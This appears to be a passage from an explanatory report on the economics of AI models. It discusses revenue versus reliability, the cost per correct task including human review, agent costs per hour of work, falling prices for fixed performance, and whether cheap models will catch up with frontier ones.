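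There is some evidence of price competition. Anthropic reported that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before, offsetting about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. Its adjusted profit margin also fell, from 19% to 15%, but the company attributes this mainly to expensive compute. The immediate pressure on its margin came from a chip shortage, whereas Marcus is concerned about what happens when chips are plentiful.

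Customers can also change supplier quickly. Quartz reports that Anthropic's share of American companies' spending on AI rose to 40%, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. This supports Marcus's view that no lead is safe. But customers who saw the products as interchangeable would have chosen the cheapest, and Anthropic was not attracting them with very low prices.

Marcus also sees cheap Chinese models as a threat, but in October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI companies earned only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue may understate the models' effect, because anyone can run an openly released model without paying its developer, and low prices can force rivals to cut theirs.

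Marcus doesn't rule out that some form of AI will repay this investment, provided it is reliable, efficient and safe, but he objects to betting so much on the present kind. Two years of fast revenue growth are evidence that customers will pay for models that still make mistakes. That growth doesn't show whether margins will hold up once the data centres now under construction open.

### Why revenue doesn't measure reliability

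Anthropic's sales are not proof that its models have become dependable, because revenue is price multiplied by usage, and either can change without any change in the success rate. Price cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue even as it released better models. New users, new products and longer answers can increase revenue while the error rate stays the same.

Where companies charge by use, failures can bring in money. Suppose a customer needs 1,000 tasks done, pays $1 per attempt and repeats each failed attempt until it succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time would need about 2,000 attempts and earn its developer $2,000. One that succeeds 90% of the time would need about 1,111 and earn $1,111. The more reliable model earns less unless the customer gives it enough extra work to make up the difference. Microsoft was moving its Copilot Cowork agent to usage-based charging in 2026, and one of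 its executives told Axios that heavy users can run up very high costs.

Revenue also depends on which tasks customers choose, so it can grow without any improvement in reliability. For example, sales of an agent that fails one time in five would rise sharply if all programmers bought it, because they can test its output, even if every company that needs to issue refunds correctly stayed away.

Repeat purchases are better evidence of usefulness, since customers who spend nine times as much as a year ago have presumably found something that works for them. But about three quarters of Anthropic's revenue comes from more than 11,900 large customers, which can afford staff to check the models' output. Their spending shows that the output is worth having once it has been checked. To judge reliability, we would also need to know how often staff correct the output and how much they now accept unchecked.

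## What does a correctly completed task cost, and is that rising or falling?

AI companies charge for failed attempts as well as successful ones. The customer's cost for a correct result depends on how many attempts it takes, who checks them, and what happens when a mistake goes undetected. Most evidence on how this cost is changing compares commercial models released at different times, so it reflects the combined effects of scale, better methods and cheaper chips.

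### What is a more reliable model worth?

Let $a$ be the cost of one attempt at a task, $c$ the cost of checking the result, and $p$ the success rate. A user who checks every result and tries again after each failure needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{a+c}{p}$$

A user who checks nothing pays for one attempt and bears a loss $L$ if it fails:

$$\text{expected cost per task} = a + (1-p)L$$

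Suppose an attempt costs $4, a check costs $30 and an unnoticed failure costs $1,000:

| Success rate | Cost if the user checks everything | Cost if the user checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $68 | $504 |
| 80% | $42.50 | $204 |
| 99% | about $34 | $14 |

Doing the check and skipping it cost the same at a success rate of about 97%, so skipping it would be too risky at 80% but sensible at 99%.

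A model with a higher success rate $p'$ repays its price if the extra cost per attempt is less than $(a+c)(p'/p-1)$ for the user who checks, or $L(p'-p)$ for the user who doesn't. With the same prices, the most that each improvement is worth per attempt is:

| Improvement in success rate | If the user checks everything | If the user checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | $20.40 | $300 |
| 80% to 99% | $8.08 | $190 |
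| 99% to 99.9% | $0.31 | $9 |

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run that raises the success rate from 99% to 99.9% without raising the cost per attempt. Users' total savings would equal the cost of the run after about 111 million tasks if they check none of the results, or after more than 3 billion if they check all of them.

For a user who can choose whether to check the model's work, each percentage point of success rate is worth more near 100%. An improvement from 40% to 45% saves only about $9 per task, because the user has to check either way. An improvement from 95% to 100% saves about $32, mostly because the user no longer has to check. In a July review of ways to measure capability, METR (2026) likewise notes that the last five points can be worth far more than five in the middle. But to skip the check, the user has to know that the model is this reliable, and confirming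 a success rate of 99.9% takes thousands of tasks.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of a correct answer by dividing the cost of an attempt by its success rate, leaving out the cost of checking. It then uses the cheapest option for each problem, which can be a human expert. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a correct answer cost $14.01 on average when the options were an expert and GPT-4o, but $2.03 when they were an expert and o3-mini, a reasoning model. Reasoning models were a waste of money on easy problems. For adding two-digit numbers, o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as a small Llama model. Having a model vote among several answers or revise its own rarely improved results enough to justify the cost of the extra tokens.

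Dividing the cost per attempt by the average success rate can badly understate the cost of retrying. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on half of a company's tasks and 5% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, which at $34 per checked attempt suggests a cost of $68 per success. Retrying every task until it succeeds would actually cost an average of $358 per task, because each hard task takes about 20 attempts. The company would do better to hand a task to a person after one or two failures.

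### How much does human review cost?

*GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), tested models on office work from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. The tasks, collected from professionals, took an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compared the models' results with human versions without being told who had made them. They rated 47.6% of the results from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the human version. The researchers also estimated that experts could save both time and money by trying the model first, reviewing its draft and doing the task themselves if the draft was unsatisfactory.

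The time needed for review limits those savings, even with a better model. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, according to *Counting the Bandages* (2026). GPT-5 writes a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders prefer it to the expert's version 39% of the time. If the expert has to redo the other 61% from scratch, the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If every draft is good enough, it is 3.56 times as fast. An instant model could raise this only to 3.7, because the expert would still have to review the drafts. The hundredfold speed-up that OpenAI announced is based only on the model's time.

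An ordinary review may take less than 109 minutes, because that is how long graders took to compare pieces of work. But if review takes 27% of the time an expert would need to do the task, a correct result costs at least 27% of the human price, even if the model is free. Automatic tests can remove much of this cost, but mainly in programming.

Requiring consistent success also lowers the estimated value of AI work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) counts the cost of four runs of the model GLM 5.2 on each task, but counts the value of the output only once. If one success in four is enough, the output is worth $93.42 and the AI costs $7.92. If at least three runs must succeed, the value falls to $71.53 at the same cost. That is still nine times the cost, but the value is measured against an expert working without AI. Against an expert who also uses AI, the net value becomes negative under the stricter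 requirements.

### Are agents becoming more expensive per hour of work?

METR's time horizons don't account for the cost of running an agent. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether horizons were growing partly because agents used ever more compute. If agents could handle tasks three times as long but cost ten times as much to run, they would become more expensive relative to people doing the same work.

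Ord used a METR chart that shows the 50% horizon each model reached at different spending limits. He divided the spending limit by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human working time. By this measure, people cost about $120 an hour, whatever the length of the task. Each model has a cheapest point, beyond which longer horizons cost more per hour. At that point, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.40 an hour and o3 about $40.

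Costs rise steeply as a model approaches its limit. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour at the point where its curve begins to flatten. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours, so a horizon 2.7 times as long takes about 25 times the total budget. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 costs $350 an hour, nearly three times a person's hourly cost, and still fails half the time.

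Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and predicted that practical use would fall increasingly behind METR's trend. He cautioned that the chart covered only a few models, that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date, and that some curves jumped at the end because models gave their answers only at the last moment. He added that METR had estimated OpenAI's costs from the price of o1, an expensive model, so the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 could be several times lower.

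In a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, a user reached the opposite conclusion after using METR's records of individual runs to estimate what each successful one cost. For tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, the cost ratio was about 3% for leading models and didn't trend upward from one model to the next. Longer successful tasks didn't have higher cost ratios than shorter ones either.

### A spending limit is not a typical cost

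The two analyses differ mainly because Ord used the spending limit and the reply used actual spending on successful runs. Suppose an agent attempts ten one-hour tasks with a limit of $20 each. It solves four for $1 each and a fifth for $20, and fails the other five after spending $20 on each:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Spending limit divided by the horizon | $20 per hour |
| Median cost of a successful run | $1 |
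| Average cost of a successful run | $4.80 |
| Total spending divided by successes | $24.80 |

The agent needs the $20 limit to solve half the tasks, so Ord's method gives a cost of $20 an hour. The reply's method gives $1 an hour, because four of the five successes cost $1 each. But the company pays $124 for five completed tasks. With a $1 limit, it would have paid $10 for four, or $2.50 each. Raising the limit from $1 to $20 adds $114 to the bill and completes one more task.

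In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a spending limit above $10. According to the reply, this is because METR calculates a horizon from tasks of all lengths, and above $10 most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from expensive successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a very long task by a much shorter horizon. For the models in the reply, this gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median cost of successes near the horizon.

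The reply's focus on successful runs has the opposite bias, because the runs that succeed may be the cheap ones. When its author included failures, the median cost ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed for most other models. Even then, a median can hide a few very expensive runs that a company still has to pay for. The costs are also approximate, because METR's data gave only total tokens for most runs and the author assumed an equal split between input and output, which have different prices. METR also used different scaffolds for different models.

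The reply's best evidence comes from limiting the spending on every run. With limits between 1/4 and 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that agents completed half the time still doubled about every three months. Because the limit also applies to failed runs, two attempts per success at the strictest setting would cost at most 1/16 of the human cost, about 6%. The estimate depends on fitted curves, and fewer models met the stricter limits, but it doesn't have the same bias towards cheap runs.

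The reply therefore gives the better estimate of what a company would normally pay an AI provider. Ord's figures are still useful to someone who wants the full horizon that METR reports, because the last part of that horizon comes from long, expensive runs. Both analyses leave out the cost of checking the output. If an attempt costs 3% of the human price and review costs another 27%, as on the office tasks, then at a 50% success rate each success costs 60% of the human price. Making the model free would only reduce that to 54%, whereas raising the success rate to 80% would reduce it to about 38%.

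Reliability matters even more on tasks longer than the horizon. If success follows Ord's half-life model and each retry starts from scratch, the cost per success, as a share of the human price, is

$$r \times 2^{t/h}$$

where $r$ is the cost ratio of one attempt, $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the 50% horizon. With $r$ at 3%, the agent is cheaper than a person on tasks up to about five times its horizon. Halving the price of an attempt extends that limit to six times the horizon, while doubling the horizon doubles the limit. With review included and $r$ at 30%, the agent loses its advantage at only 1.7 times the horizon. The real limits may be longer, since success on very long tasks seems to fall more slowly than this model predicts.

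### When experiments cost more than the model

An agent's bill can also include computer time for the work itself. In July 2026, METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR interviewed two of them and estimated that each further 1% improvement now takes people about 16 hours of work and costs roughly $2,500.

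METR then looked for the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress, which it calls the expenditure horizon. Below that budget, the agent makes more progress for the same money. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the longest expenditure horizon was about $3,000. At METR's rate, a person would achieve a 1.5% improvement for $3,750, while the agents' runs cost around $10,000.

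Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free tokens would have cut the cost of those runs by only 10% to 30%. METR thinks its setup encouraged wasteful experiments but doubts that cheaper runs would change the expenditure horizons much. The human cost is a rough estimate. These budgets are probably out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models. The test also did not measure researchers working with agents, a combination that might do better than either alone.

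### The price of the same performance

We can measure how much the same result costs a year later, or how much the best available result costs each year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT measured both in *The Price of Progress* (2025). For April 2024 to November 2025, they combined past token prices with records of how many tokens each model used on a test. From these, they estimated how fast the price of achieving a given score fell among models that offered either a better score or a lower price than earlier ones.

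On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell about fivefold a year. On mock AIME problems, it fell about twelvefold. The researchers used openly released models to separate the causes. Any company can run these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the computing:

| Source of the yearly price fall | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition among sellers | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
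| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Better methods | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

Better methods contribute the most in both columns. They include everything else that makes a given score cheaper to reach, such as better training data and training small models to imitate large ones. The hardware factor may be slightly too high, because the researchers treat a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost, when it lowers cost by only 23%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the hardware factor at about 1.3, which would raise the estimate for methods on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to about 3.5, well within the 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

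Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores but 1.7-fold for the lowest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but it was based on 13 data points and the interval ran from a price increase to a 32-fold fall. The evidence is much better for exam questions, then, than for the long software tasks that Ord and the LessWrong reply disagree about. Buyers also had to keep switching models to get the full benefit. Across all openly released models, including those that were poor value, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year.

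Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends are possible because record scores took larger models and longer reasoning. If the price of a fixed amount of inference falls to a tenth but a new record takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the previous one. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a constant price improved about half as fast as scores overall, so roughly half the progress came with higher spending. In mathematics and software, a much smaller share of the progress came with higher spending.

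Ord estimates that o3 at its limit cost nearly three times as much as a person. If the price of the same performance then fell five- to tenfold a year, it would match the human price within six to eight months. Agents in practical use could therefore stay a little behind METR's trend without falling further behind each year. The cost of human review would not fall in the same way, so it would make up a growing share of the total cost.

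### Better methods may need large budgets

Falling prices depend heavily on better methods, and some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Earlier research had estimated that new methods made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

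Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that become more valuable with scale. Around 2017, developers began to replace the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, which current language models use. Later they adopted the Chinchilla balance between model size and training text. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes with otherwise comparable methods, and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. To match the transformer, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute at a fairly high loss and 29 times as much at a lower loss.

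A small difference in scaling exponents can produce a large saving. Suppose the old method has exponent $\alpha_1$ and the new one a larger exponent $\alpha_2$. If the old method needs compute $C$ to reach some loss, the saving from switching grows as

$$C^{\,1-\alpha_1/\alpha_2}$$

With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the saving grows as $C^{0.2}$, so it becomes 16 times as large when compute grows a millionfold.

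Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their curves to estimate a total gain of 3,360 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a scale typical of notable models in 2023, but only about 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale. Changes to the transformer since 2017 barely affected its exponent, which fits Liu and Gore's hypothesis of fixed exponents.

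The extrapolation is very long, since the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multiples could change considerably.

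This result also complicates estimates of algorithmic progress. Many of them assume that a new method in effect multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes that assumption in its main analysis but notes that the gain could instead be larger at larger compute budgets. If so, measured efficiency can rise without any new methods, just because companies train larger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithms would have little effect until developers had more chips.

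### Will cheap models catch up?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses scaling laws to predict that cheap models will nearly match expensive ones. It compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The second developer's compute grows much faster, but the extra compute reduces its loss by less and less as the loss approaches the irreducible floor.

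Their formula, with a compute exponent of 0.155, gives the results below. The last column assumes that errors fall in proportion to reducible loss:

| Years | Larger training budget | Difference in loss | Small model's errors for each error by the large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | about $340 million | 0.09 | 7 |
| 15 | about $200 billion | 0.03 | 19 |

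The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the budgets keep diverging. Among real models, the best in a fixed price range were closing in on the leaders on MMLU-Pro, but the gap seemed constant or growing when the researchers compared models by size. They warned that reinforcement learning, synthetic data and competition between models could break the pattern.

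The last column of the table shows the main objection, which comes partly from the same research group. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap eventually vanishes on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score, as long as both models' compute keeps growing exponentially. The gap can persist on a measure that has no maximum. Suppose that after ten years the small model makes 10 errors per 1,000 steps and the large one makes 1.4. Their accuracies, 99% and 99.86%, look almost the same on a chart, but if every error ruins a task, the large model can complete tasks about seven times as long. The factor of seven is only illustrative, because errors may not fall in proportion to loss.

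The forecast also assumes that small developers benefit as much from new methods as large ones. If methods improved only 20-fold at small scale between 2012 and 2023, the yearly improvement was about 1.3-fold instead of 2.8-fold. Using that rate for the small developer and changing nothing else, the difference in loss after 15 years would be 0.20 instead of 0.03. This probably overstates the difference, because $1,000 buys much more compute than the 10¹⁶ FLOP on which the 20-fold figure is based. Large companies can also keep their best methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues argue that neither problem prevents eventual convergence on bounded measures, provided some progress still reaches everyone, but convergence could take much longer.

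A buyer's choice therefore depends on how much an extra success is worth. If a cheap model reads 99.9% of invoices correctly and a person corrects the rest, a model that reads 99.99% correctly saves only about nine corrections per 10,000 invoices. The same tenfold reduction in errors may be worth a much higher price to a company that wants an agent to work unattended for a week.
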